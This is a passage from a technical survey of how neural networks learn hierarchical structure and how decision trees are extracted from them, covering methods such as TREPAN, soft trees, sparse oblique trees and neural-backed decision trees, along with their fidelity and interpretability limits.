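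The formula comes from comparing a signal, the difference in string frequencies between classes, with sampling error. Synonyms have the same pattern of frequencies across classes, so a network can use these patterns to group them. Let v be the number of symbols at each level. A class can generate the string at a given position in about mᴸ ways, spread over mv possible strings, so the relative differences in frequency between classes are about √(mv/mᴸ). With P examples, each combination of string and class appears about P/(nmv) times, which gives a relative sampling error of √(nmv/P). This error falls below the signal once P exceeds n·mᴸ.

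Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed that this signal is important by removing it. When they chose the rules so that every string was equally common in every class, deep networks performed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs.

They also swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's activations changed. Once a convolutional network had enough data, swaps at the lowest level had little effect from the second layer on, swaps at the next level had little effect from the third layer on, and so on. So these networks show the layer-by-layer progression that was missing from the percolation experiment, although it runs from small parts up to the whole. The researchers gave the networks one more layer than the tree had levels, which may have made such an orderly progression more likely.

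### Later work on trees of parts

Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, proved that a deep convolutional network can learn such a model from roughly mᴸ examples. The proof assumes that the layers are trained one after another and that the network's design already matches the shape of the tree, though not its rules. They did not prove the other half of the conjecture, that shallow networks need exponentially more data.

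Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, trained networks to predict a missing symbol instead of a class, which is closer to how language models learn. Both transformers and convolutional networks learned the tree in stages, first using the symbols closest to the missing one and then gradually larger parts of the string. With m synonyms per symbol, each further level took about m² times as much data for a transformer but only m times as much for a convolutional network. If m is 4, that is 16 times as much for the transformer and 4 times for the convolutional network. The convolutional network needs less data because it applies the same weights at every position, so what it learns about synonyms in one place helps everywhere else.

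This study also tested what the last layer represented. Replacing a hidden symbol and everything below it in the tree changed the representation considerably. Once the network had learned that level, keeping the symbol and replacing only the string it generated had little effect. The network had therefore learned to represent the hidden symbols, which never appear in its input.

*How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) compared transformers with belief propagation, an algorithm that calculates the exact probability of every symbol in the tree. The trained transformers gave nearly the same probabilities, even for random strings unlike their training data. This is stronger evidence than high accuracy alone that they learned the tree's structure, because a network that relied on shortcuts would probably not match the algorithm on such strings. Earlier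 in training, the transformers' predictions were closer to those of versions of the algorithm that used only the lower levels of the tree.

In the trained transformers, successive attention layers combined symbols over increasingly long distances, mirroring the tree's structure. Garnier-Brun and colleagues show how a transformer could perform belief propagation this way, and their probe results are consistent with the proposal. Here too, the transformers had as many layers as the tree had levels.

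It is less clear how closely real language resembles these planted trees. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) studied this by building tree-shaped language models, called tree-grams, that combine neighbouring words into larger and larger units. On simple children's stories, tree-grams predicted about as well as large transformers for contexts of up to about eight tokens (words or pieces of words). With longer contexts, up to the limit of 32, they fell behind deep transformers.

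Das and colleagues caution that better training methods might close this gap, so the gap doesn't prove that longer passages lack a tree structure. The good results on short contexts are also limited evidence for a tree structure, since a flexible model can predict a few words well without matching the process that produced them.

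## Extracting a tree by imitating the network

Most networks have no planted tree to compare against. The usual way to get a tree from such a network is to train one to copy its outputs. We record the network's outputs on a set of inputs, fit a decision tree to these input-output pairs, and measure the tree's fidelity on fresh inputs. Unlike exact conversion, this needs no access to the weights and lets us make the tree as small as we like, but the tree will normally disagree with the network on some inputs.

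Because the tree learns from the network's outputs instead of the true labels, any disagreement with the network counts as the tree's error. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) fits a shallow tree to a graph network's predictions and uses fidelity, the tree's agreement with the network, to separate extraction errors from the network's own errors. A tree with high average fidelity can still have one branch that matches the network poorly, so *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning about trees, attaches a fidelity to each leaf.

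### TREPAN

Conventional tree learners run short of data at deeper nodes, because every split divides the remaining examples. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, pointed out that a tree learning to imitate a network can avoid this problem, since the network can label as many new inputs as we want. Their algorithm, TREPAN, is based on this idea.

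TREPAN first replaces the labels of the training examples with the network's answers. Before choosing a split at a node, it collects at least 1,000 inputs that reach the node, generating new ones if there are too few training examples. It generates an input by drawing each variable at random from its distribution in the training data, subject to the splits higher up the path. The network labels the new inputs, and TREPAN looks for the split that best separates the labels.

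A split can have the form "at least m of these n conditions hold". TREPAN starts with the best single condition and tries adding others one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. One such split can express a majority vote, while an axis-aligned tree would have to be enormous to do the same.

TREPAN also chooses where to grow next. For each unfinished branch it estimates

reach × (1 − fidelity),

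where reach is the share of all inputs that arrive there. Suppose 40% of inputs reach one branch, where the tree already agrees with the network 95% of the time, and 10% reach another, where it agrees 70% of the time. The scores are 0.02 and 0.03, so TREPAN expands the smaller branch first. A branch becomes a leaf once TREPAN is confident that at least 95% of its inputs belong to one class. In the experiments, growth also stopped at 15 splits.

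Craven and Shavlik tested this on networks with at most 40 hidden units. They compared the trees with those from C4.5, a standard program that learns directly from the data:

| Data | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
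| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The copied trees were more accurate than the conventional ones on every data set, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer splits. On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree had 10 splits with 36 conditions in total, while C4.5's had 155 splits with one condition each.

Fidelity can be high simply because both models are usually right, so it helps to count how many of the network's mistakes the tree repeats. With two classes, exactly one model is wrong whenever they disagree. On the votes, the network is wrong on 7.8% of cases, the tree is wrong on 9.2%, and they disagree on 4.1%. Both are therefore wrong on (7.8 + 9.2 − 4.1)/2, or about 6.5% of cases, so the tree repeats more than four fifths of the network's mistakes. On promoters, by the same calculation, both are wrong on less than 4% of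 cases, or two fifths of the network's mistakes. The promoter tree is a decent classifier but a much weaker guide to that network's mistakes.

TREPAN draws each variable independently, so in the four-item world it could generate an item with both petals and fins. The tree may then waste some of its splits copying the network's outputs for items that don't exist.

### Training a soft tree on the network's probabilities

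Frosst and Hinton made the tree itself trainable by gradient descent. Split i sends an input x to the right with probability

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where a larger β makes the decision sharper. The probability Pₗ(x) of reaching leaf l is, as before, a product, with pᵢ for each right turn on the path and 1 − pᵢ for each left turn. Each leaf has a fixed distribution Qₗ over the classes, which training adjusts but which doesn't depend on the input. If T is the target distribution, the loss for one input is

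L(x) = −Σₗ Pₗ(x) Σₖ Tₖ log Qₗₖ.

(The published equation also takes the logarithm of the sum, but the sum is negative, and the description in words fits the formula without that step.) Suppose the target is a 3, and the tree sends 80% of the input to a leaf that gives 3 a probability of 0.9 and 20% to a leaf that gives it 0.1. The loss is 0.8 × 0.11 + 0.2 × 2.30, or about 0.55, mostly from the second leaf. Training can reduce the loss by sending more of the input to the first leaf or by changing what the leaves predict.

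Frosst and Hinton set T to a mixture of the true label and the network's probabilities. These probabilities contain more information than the label alone. For example, if the network gives a badly written 4 some chance of being a 9, the tree learns that the 4 looks like a 9.

Training often got stuck with splits that sent nearly everything one way, so Frosst and Hinton added a penalty. Let αᵢ be the average probability of going right at split i, weighted by how much of each input arrives there. The penalty is

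−λ Σᵢ (½ log αᵢ + ½ log(1 − αᵢ)).

The penalty for one split is 0.69λ when the inputs divide evenly and 1.20λ when they divide 90 to 10. Its strength halves with each level down, since uneven splits may be appropriate near the bottom of the tree.

This improved accuracy but makes the root harder to interpret, because the penalty is strongest there and favors an even split whether or not the network makes one. The Connect 4 tree, whose root separates edge games from centre games, was presumably trained with the same penalty.

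On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the network reached 99.21% test accuracy. A soft tree with eight levels of splits reached at most 94.45% when trained on the labels and 96.76% when trained on the mixture, so imitation closed about half of the gap to the network. On a set of printed letters, imitation raised the tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, while the group of networks used as the teacher reached 95.9%.

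Frosst and Hinton report accuracy rather than fidelity, but the accuracy figures put bounds on fidelity. The digit tree is wrong on 3.24% of images and the network on 0.79%, so they disagree on between 2.45% and 4.03%, which puts fidelity between about 96% and 97.6%. For the letters, fidelity can be no higher than about 85%, which is too low for the tree to replace its teachers.

In a smaller tree with four levels, a reader can see what a split tests. When an image reaches one of the lower splits, only 3 and 8 are still likely, and the split checks for ink in the two places where closing the gaps would turn a 3 into an 8. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, object that a soft tree is a black box because every input passes through every split. Frosst and Hinton avoid this by using only the most probable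 leaf, but Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán maintain that fully replacing the soft splits with hard ones considerably reduces accuracy.

### Trees on the layers of a network

A surrogate tree can also take its inputs from inside the network. Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs*, did this for every layer of networks with ten hidden layers of 100 ReLU units. They recorded which units in a layer were on for each training image, labelled each distinct pattern with its most common class, and trained a conventional tree on the patterns. Every split therefore asks whether one unit is on. These are the averages for three networks trained on MNIST:

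| Layer | Distinct patterns | Splits in the tree | Tree's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.6% |
| 2 | 52,265 | 1,341 | 95.7% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.5% |
| 4 | 5,236 | 33 | 97.8% |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.9% |
| 7 | 161 | 9 | 97.9% |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.8% |

In the first layer, almost every one of the 55,000 images has its own pattern. By the seventh, images of the same digit share a few patterns, and the tree has only nine splits, the minimum for ten classes. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the first-layer tree has more than 8,000 splits, and the trees again become far smaller in later layers.

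The trees extracted from later layers are short because the earlier layers have already done most of the sorting, much as a single split on the final output reproduces any yes-or-no classifier. The difference in length doesn't show that the network itself runs a long tree in its early layers and a short one later. A short tree also doesn't have to separate broad categories first. In the last layer of one network, the root tests a unit that is on only for zeros, so the first split separates zeros from the other digits.

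The on–off patterns also leave out how strongly each unit is on, which the network uses. In a narrower network, four odd-looking 5s had the same pattern in the fifth layer as 3,221 3s. No tree on these patterns can tell the 5s from the 3s, yet the network classified every training image correctly, so it must have relied on how strongly the units were on.

### Sparse oblique trees

Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2021), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, kept the strengths of the activations and used oblique splits. They divided an image network into a part that computes features and a part that classifies them, and trained a tree to mimic only the second part. Their main example was VGG16, which they adapted to 16 classes of photographs. The tree's inputs were the 8,192 activations of the network's last convolutional layer.

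Good oblique splits are hard to find. *Convergence Rates of Oblique Regression Trees for Flexible Function Libraries* (Cattaneo, Chandak and Klusowski, 2023) cites a formula by which an exhaustive search for one split among 100 data points with 10 variables could take about 2 × 10¹⁶ evaluations, compared with at most 1,000 for an axis-aligned split. Hada and colleagues use an approximate method called Tree Alternating Optimization, which minimizes the tree's errors plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of all the split weights. This penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. If all the weights in a split become zero, the split sends every input the same way, and the algorithm deletes it.

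The algorithm starts with a complete tree that has random weights and improves it one level at a time, from the bottom up, while holding the rest fixed. Each leaf takes the most common class among the inputs that reach it. For each split, the algorithm sends every arriving input down both branches and labels it with the branch that currently gives the better answer. It then fits the split to these labels by logistic regression. Splits on the same level never receive the same input, so the algorithm can fit them all at once. It repeats the whole process about 40 times.

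This program keeps refitting the root to suit the splits below it, whereas conventional programs never return to an earlier split. It could therefore find a root like r, which looks useless in the three-test tree of Banerjee and colleagues until the lower splits test a and b. It can still get stuck in a tree that isn't the best one.

VGG16 had a test error of 6.8%. Here are the trees that Hada and colleagues trained on its activations, including a conventional axis-aligned one:

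| Tree | Splits | Activations used | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis-aligned | 690 | 619 | 21.2% |
| Oblique, λ = 0.01 | 25 | 4,423 | 7.6% |
| Oblique, λ = 1 | 19 | 1,366 | 7.9% |
| Oblique, λ = 33 | 15 | 408 | 9.6% |

The results were similar for LeNet5, a small network for handwritten digits. The network had a test error of 0.61%, and a tree with 13 splits on its activations had a test error of 1.67%. These trees learned from the true labels rather than the networks' predictions, but the two would have been nearly the same because the networks made almost no mistakes on the training images.

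The smallest VGG16 tree has one leaf per class and seems to group the classes by the backgrounds of their photographs. Airliners and warplanes are grouped with school buses, fire engines and sports cars, while container ships and speedboats are grouped with killer whales, bald eagles and coral reefs. Goldfish are on their own, perhaps because the training images show them in bowls. Hada and colleagues suggest that the network might misclassify an eagle standing on a road.

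They also checked whether the small number of activations is a property of VGG16. They mixed the 8,192 activations with a rotation, which loses no information. A tree that could use all the mixed activations did as well as before, but one restricted to 335 of them had an error of 11.3%. So the network seems to have small groups of units that matter for particular classes, though it didn't need them to be accurate.

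### Using the tree to change the network's answers

A tree that splits on particular activations gives us testable predictions about the network. VGG16's activations come from ReLU units, so they are never negative, and the tree's splits have offsets of almost zero. At such a split, an input z goes right if w·z is at least zero. Suppose the weights are 2, 1 and −3 and the activations are 1, 2 and 1. The sum is 1, so the input goes right. If we set the first two activations to zero, the sum is −3 and the input goes left. Setting every activation with a positive weight to zero sends any input left, as long as some activation with a negative weight is nonzero. Hada and colleagues also add small positive amounts to the activations that favor the chosen branch, to keep inputs away from the boundary.

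To force the answer "Siberian husky", they apply this procedure at every split on the path to the husky leaf. To prevent it, they apply the procedure only at the last split, in the opposite direction. They make the same changes to the activations in VGG16, without changing its weights, and its final layers then produce the answer. Each change depends on about 200 of the 8,192 activations.

Forcing worked for all 16 classes on nearly every image. Preventing a class worked better for some classes than for others, and the network still assigned some images to the forbidden class. Redirecting one class to its neighbour in the tree, such as airliners to warplanes, mostly worked, though a few airliners ended up in other classes. When Hada and colleagues set all activations to zero except the 17% that the tree uses, the network classified images about as well as before.

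Forcing a class is the easiest of these tests to pass. As Hada and colleagues note, one could replace every image's activations with a fixed set that the network already classifies as a husky. Blocking one class while leaving the rest unchanged is harder, and the results there were less consistent. Still, the tree did better than simpler surrogates. When Hada and colleagues used a sparse linear classifier or the axis-aligned tree to choose the activations, they couldn't reliably force any class.

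These experiments show that the named activations affect the named classes, but not that VGG16 uses them in the tree's order, because each change applies to every image, whichever branch of the tree it would follow.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán tested a tree's explanation by editing an image. Their tree for Fashion-MNIST uses 32 of LeNet5's activations to distinguish bags from sneakers. These activations respond mainly to the upper left of the image, where a bag has a corner and a shoe has a gap. The network had misclassified an oddly shaped bag as a shoe. Drawing in the missing corner led both the tree and the network to classify it as a bag. Although this was only one image, the tree had correctly predicted which edit would change the network's classification.

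### Explaining one prediction at a time

A local surrogate only has to imitate the network near a single input. LIME usually does this with a linear model. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) replace the linear model with a neural decision tree. They train an ordinary tree on slightly altered copies of the input, convert it into a small network much as Biau and colleagues do, soften its thresholds, and continue training it by gradient descent.

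They tested this on a network with four hidden layers and eight data sets. Fidelity here is the surrogate's R² on the network's outputs near the input. The table shows four of the eight:

| Data | Linear model | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Ames house prices | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

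The neural tree had the highest fidelity on every data set except Ames, where the linear model did better. But its explanations, which give each variable a weight, changed more from run to run. On the digits, the average similarity between explanations of the same input was 0.82, compared with 0.98 for the linear model (1 would mean the weights always had the same proportions). Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation can help in finding a more faithful explanation. That seems optimistic, because the network and the input are the same every time. Someone who runs the method once cannot tell which parts of the explanation came from the random sampling.

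### Different trees with the same fidelity

The two trees for the four-item network showed that we can't use fidelity to determine which of several trees is the network's own. In practice, sampling also causes this problem, because a slightly different set of queries can change an early split and then everything below it. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, warn that many published surrogate trees may reflect the particular data used to build them more than the teacher. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) likewise argues that a surrogate's structure has to be stable before anyone interprets it.

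Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to keep querying the teacher until a new sample would probably lead to the same split. Suppose the best two splits differ by Δ in how much they reduce Gini impurity, and V/n is the variance of that difference in a sample of n queries. A second sample varies as much as the first, so the gap has to exceed z√(2V/n), where z is 1.645 for a 5% risk of choosing differently. This gives

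n > 2z²V/Δ².

Halving the gap between the splits therefore quadruples the number of queries needed. If 1,000 queries leave a 31% risk that a new sample would favor the other split, reducing the risk to 5% takes about 11,000 queries. When two splits are tied, as the movement and flight tests are by Gini impurity in the four-item example, no number of queries is enough. Zhou and colleagues set a maximum number of queries and accept whichever split is ahead when they reach it.

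A tree's shape can depend on the method even when the tree is perfectly reproducible. With entropy instead of Gini impurity, the four-item tree will split on movement first every time, but this results from entropy and the data. The method's settings also affect the shape. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán show several trees trained on LeNet5's activations for Fashion-MNIST, two of which have test errors of 11.7% and 12.4%. One root divides the 60,000 training images into groups of about 34,300 and 25,700, and the other into groups of about 28,900 and 31,100, so at least 3,000 images must be on different sides of the two roots.

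In defence of surrogates, Zhou and colleagues point out that if the tree replaces the network, as Frosst and Hinton's does, its path is the actual reason for each prediction, even if chance helped to shape the tree. Hada and colleagues found that five random starting trees led to very similar results. They concede that a different tree might name different activations, but argue that their findings still hold because they tested the changes in the network itself. This is a good defence of their claims about particular activations, but it gives less support to the hierarchy of backgrounds, since other arrangements of the same classes might pass the same tests.

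### Fidelity outside the sampled inputs

A fidelity score applies only to inputs like those used to measure it. Eshbaugh (2025) demonstrated this with linear surrogates in *Faithful to What?*, though the problem is the same for trees. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80% of the income range, then trained a linear model to copy it. The linear model reproduced about 65% of the variation in the network's outputs within that range, but only 29% for the lowest incomes.

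For the highest incomes, fidelity stayed at about 65%, but the network had become so inaccurate there that the surrogate predicted prices better. In another test, on medical insurance costs, a surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's outputs but predicted the true costs worse than a linear model trained directly on the data (R² of 0.67 against 0.78). The remaining 8% of the variation contained what made the network more accurate than a linear model.

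Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán reply that a surrogate doesn't need to match the network everywhere, because real data occupy only a tiny region of the input space. Another answer is to use TREPAN's approach to generate queries in whatever region matters and measure fidelity there. Both answers are reasonable for describing a network's ordinary behavior, but verification requires a surrogate that provably equals the network on every input of interest.

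The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* separates such surrogates from those whose fidelity is only measured. It cites Vidal and Schiffer, who showed that even checking whether one tree equals a given collection of trees is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

### The cost of a readable tree

Smaller trees usually copy the network less accurately. Cutting the VGG16 tree from 25 splits to 15 raised its error from 7.6% to 9.6%. Large trees can also be hard to read. Frosst and Hinton's digit tree has 255 splits with 784 weights each, so a single path of eight splits involves more than 6,000 weights. The tree still performs well below the network.

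Cattaneo and colleagues dispute that accuracy and interpretability always conflict. They prove that, under suitable conditions, oblique trees can predict about as well as neural networks on the kind of functions that a one-hidden-layer network computes. But their theory concerns accuracy and allows splits that combine many variables, so it doesn't guarantee that a person could understand the tree.

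An extracted tree may perform worse than the network partly because the search missed a better tree of the same size. The 2026 survey notes that solvers for provably optimal trees could use a network's outputs in place of the true labels to find the best possible copy of a given size, at least for trees shallow enough to search. The large gap between the axis-aligned and oblique trees on VGG16 shows that the choice of tests also matters a lot.

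However, counting splits can make a tree seem easier to understand than it is. The 15-split tree on VGG16 fits on a page, but its tests are weighted sums that draw on 408 activations. Hada and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no systematic way to determine what concepts such activations represent.

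## Reading a tree of classes from the final layer

In *NBDT*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2021) build a tree from a network's existing weights instead of training a surrogate tree on the network's answers. They start from an ordinary image classifier with a linear final layer, and the resulting neural-backed decision tree (NBDT) has one leaf for each class.

### Building the tree

The final layer has one weight vector per class. To classify an image, the network takes the inner product of each vector with the image's final representation, x, and picks the class with the highest score. AIhub points out that this flat classifier is already a simple tree, with every leaf attached directly to the root, and an NBDT adds levels between the root and the leaves.

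The method scales the class vectors to the same length, merges the two most similar ones into a group, and keeps merging until a single root remains. Each inner node gets the average of the class vectors below it. Wan and colleagues call the result an induced hierarchy.

An invented example has four classes with two-dimensional weight vectors: canary (4, 3), salmon (4, −3), oak (−3, 4) and rose (−4, 3). All four vectors have length 5. The cosine similarity is 0.96 for oak and rose, 0.28 for canary and salmon, and zero or negative for every other pair. So oak and rose merge first, then canary and salmon, and then the two groups. The animal node gets the vector (4, 0) and the plant node gets (−3.5, 3.5).

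### Hard and soft routing

Hard routing starts at the root and always moves to the child with the higher score. Soft routing treats the hierarchy as a soft tree, with a softmax turning the scores at each node into probabilities, and picks the most probable leaf. Suppose the network receives three pictures of canaries, with these representations:

| x | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Animal | Plant | Flat | Hard | Soft |
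|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1) | 1.1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.35 | canary | canary | canary |
| (0.1, 0.3) | 1.3 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | canary | oak | canary |
| (1, 3) | 13 | −5 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 7 | canary | oak | oak |

For the second picture, the canary has the highest score of the four classes, but hard routing goes to the plants and ends at the oak. A group's score is the average of its members' scores, and the salmon's low score pulls the animals' average below the plants'. Soft routing still picks the canary because the two probabilities at the root are fairly close. The canary's probability is 0.43 × 0.86, or about 0.37, while the oak's is 0.57 × 0.60, or about 0.34.

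The third representation is the second one multiplied by ten. This doesn't affect the flat classifier or hard routing, but it makes the probabilities more extreme. The root now gives plants a probability of 95%, and soft routing makes the same mistake as hard routing.

### Training the network to fit the tree

Wan and colleagues reduce such mistakes with a tree supervision loss, which they add to the usual loss during training:

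L = β · CE(flat probabilities, label) + ω · CE(tree probabilities, label).

CE is the cross-entropy, which for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The tree probabilities come from soft routing. The weight ω starts at zero because the tree term slows learning while the class vectors are still meaningless. It then rises to 0.5 or 5, depending on the data set, while β shrinks.

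The third canary has a flat loss of only 0.02, so ordinary training would barely adjust the network for it, but its tree loss is 3.05. The usual loss always lowers the scores of wrong classes, whereas the tree loss here raises the salmon's score because that raises the average for animals. Training on the tree loss therefore tends to make the members of a group more alike, which builds part of the tree into the network.

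Wan and colleagues take the hierarchy from a network trained in the ordinary way and then, where possible, train another from scratch with the tree loss. They fine-tune the original only when they can't reproduce its accuracy. The finished network may therefore not be the one the tree came from.

The effect is large on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and on TinyImageNet, which has 200. These are the accuracies for ResNet18, a residual network with 18 layers, using soft routing for the trees:

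| Model | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, flat | 75.92% | 64.13% |
| Tree without the tree loss | 61.93% | 45.51% |
| Tree with the tree loss | 77.09% | 64.23% |
| Network trained with the tree loss, flat | 76.96% | 66.55% |

Without the extra training, the tree is a poor copy of the flat classifier. Their accuracies differ by 14 points on CIFAR-100 and 18 on TinyImageNet, so the two must disagree on at least that percentage of images. With the extra training, the tree matches or beats the original network, but part of this gain comes from the new loss, not the tree structure. On TinyImageNet, the retrained network is more than two points more accurate than the original even when used as a flat classifier.

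On ImageNet, the trained tree reached 61.26% accuracy with ResNet18, compared with 60.76% for the original network. With the stronger EfficientNet, it reached 76.60%, compared with 77.23% for the original. *Neural-Backed Decision Trees*, the software page by Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, lists earlier ImageNet results of 75.13% for soft routing and 74.79% for hard routing, so the choice of routing can matter fairly little on trained networks.

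### Does it matter which tree?

WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from specific to general, provides a ready-made tree of classes. Wan and colleagues argue that this tree reflects meaning more than appearance. For example, it puts birds closer to cats than to planes, although photographs of birds and planes both tend to show sky. A WordNet tree scored 74.08% on CIFAR-100 and 60.26% on TinyImageNet, three to four points below the induced hierarchy.

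Among conventional trees built on the network's features, one that chose splits by the drop in entropy scored 64.45% and 52.09%, and an oblique one scored 38.67% and 15.63%. These trees differ from the induced hierarchy in both how they make each decision and how they group the classes, so the WordNet hierarchy is the fairer comparison.

The WordNet tree, presumably trained with the same loss, did far better than the network's own tree did without that loss. Training seems to matter more than whether the tree came from the network. A random grouping of classes would test this further. The software can generate one, but the published comparison doesn't include it.

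Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, ran this control in a related design. They kept the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, fixed and trained a tree on top of it. Each node scores the image on a few described properties, such as pointed ears. They grouped the classes at random, by the weights of a linear classifier as in an NBDT, or by the average CLIP representation of each class:

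| Grouping | CIFAR-100 | Bird species | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 69.97% | 60.44% | 60.35% |
| Classifier weights | 71.13% | 66.24% | 70.84% |
| Average representations | 72.16% | 65.79% | 71.24% |

On CIFAR-100, the random tree is only about one point behind the tree from the weights, so good accuracy there is weak evidence that the grouping is right. On TinyImageNet it is ten points behind, so the similarities between classes are clearly useful there, though they can also be found outside the classifier's weights. CLIP couldn't adapt to any of the trees, and a network trained from scratch might do better with a random tree.

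Wang and Paschke also note that a fixed tree assumes the classes form a hierarchy, which may be wrong for tasks with overlapping categories.

### What the grouping depends on

Two networks that compute the same function can have different induced hierarchies. Suppose we multiply the first number in every representation by 10 and divide the first weight of every class by 10. Every class score stays the same, but the class vectors are now canary (0.4, 3), salmon (0.4, −3), oak (−0.3, 4) and rose (−0.4, 3), so the root separates the salmon from the canary and the two plants. The tree therefore depends on how strongly the network scales each feature, which is a real property of the representation that training influences.

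Long training can also weaken the similarities that the method relies on. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that late in training, the class vectors of image classifiers approach an arrangement with equal angles between every pair. If four classes reached it exactly, every pair would have a cosine of −1/3. Clustering would still return a tree, but there would be no basis for merging one pair before another. According to *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), this arrangement traditionally appears when the classes are equally common and the number of classes is at most one more than the number of dimensions in the representation.

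Real networks only approach this limit. When Wan and colleagues built trees from partly trained weights and updated the trees during training, their best result on CIFAR-100 was 76.04%, about a point lower than with trees built from fully trained weights. So full training doesn't seem to have erased the useful similarities in their networks.

The tree is built from the final weights alone, so any two networks with the same final weights get the same tree, whatever their earlier layers do. Routing uses only the class scores, which are available only after every layer has run. In the example, the network has already computed a score for the rose before the tree separates animals from plants. An NBDT therefore shows which classes are similar at the output. The order of its splits doesn't show that the network separates animals from plants in an early layer and birds from fish in a later one.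 The probes that Alsallakh and colleagues trained on individual layers are better evidence of where the network makes those separations.

The hierarchy can be useful without any claim about earlier layers. *HCL-FF* (2026) uses the same clustering to produce broad categories for training a different network, so people don't have to define the categories by hand.

### Naming the nodes

To name a node, Wan and colleagues look up the most specific WordNet category that contains all the classes below it, so a node above only cat and dog is named "mammal". They treat this name as a hypothesis and test it on classes the network has never seen. If a node separates animals from vehicles, it should send elephants to the animal side.

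For a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose classes are all animals or vehicles, the root sent roughly 80 to 95% of images from unseen CIFAR-100 classes to the expected side. In a harder test on 71 classes from TinyImageNet, it sent 74.79% to the correct side. An ordinary network's predicted class was on the correct side for 66.08% of the images, so the tree loss seems to have helped the network learn the broader distinction between animals and vehicles.

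The tree scored 67.78% at telling carnivores from ungulates (hoofed animals), and the ordinary network scored 51.37%. This comparison seems to give the tree an advantage, because its node chooses between only two answers, while the ordinary network can also wrongly answer "frog" or "truck".

The names fail for other unseen classes. The network classified 88% of seashore photographs as vehicles with a blue background, mostly ships, and 90% of teddy bears as animals. The node whose WordNet name would be "animal or vehicle" evidently also responds to water and fur. WordNet has no categories for backgrounds or shapes, and according to AIhub, it has names for only some of the nodes on ImageNet.

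The groups also vary between networks. A wide residual network with 97.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 separated the animals from the vehicles, while a smaller one with 93.64% grouped the frog, cat and airplane together. Wan and colleagues conclude that more accurate networks have more sensible trees. This may be true, but two networks are little evidence for it.

### What the human studies measured

Wan and colleagues count a model as interpretable if people can tell when it has made a sizable mistake. In their main test of this, participants saw three images and had to pick the one the model had misclassified. When shown all of the tree's decisions except the last, they picked correctly in 237 of 600 responses. When shown saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affected the prediction, they picked correctly in 87.

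The tree did nearly three times as well as the saliency maps, but random guessing would succeed about 200 times. The saliency maps were therefore misleading, and the tree's explanations were only slightly better than guessing, partly because about 37% of the tree's errors happened at the final decision, which participants couldn't see.

Another study used images so blurred that people working alone classified only 27% of them correctly. Participants then saw two conflicting predictions, one from the tree with its decisions and one from an ordinary network with a saliency map. Each model was right on 30% of the images, and both were wrong on the remaining 40%. Participants agreed with the tree in 52% of responses and with the network in 28%.

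In a third study, 65.9% of those who chose between the two kinds of explanation preferred the tree's, and 73.5% did when the prediction was wrong. It is worrying that people preferred the tree's explanations most when it was wrong and trusted it more than its accuracy justified, though Wan and colleagues present these results as improved trust.

### Trees built in by design

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2021) introduces ProtoTree, a model with a tree built into its architecture. A convolutional network turns the image into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, one for each region. Each node of the tree has a prototype, a learned vector that stands for a part of an image, such as a red chest. The node finds the region whose vector is closest to its prototype, at distance d, and sends the image right ("part present") with probability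 e⁻ᵈ, which is 90% at a distance of 0.1 and 37% at a distance of 1.

Training adjusts the convolutional network, the prototypes and the class probabilities in the leaves. Nauta and colleagues then delete leaves that don't favour any class, along with the nodes that become unnecessary. They also replace each prototype with the nearest region from a training image so that people can look at it. Neither step noticeably changed the accuracy.

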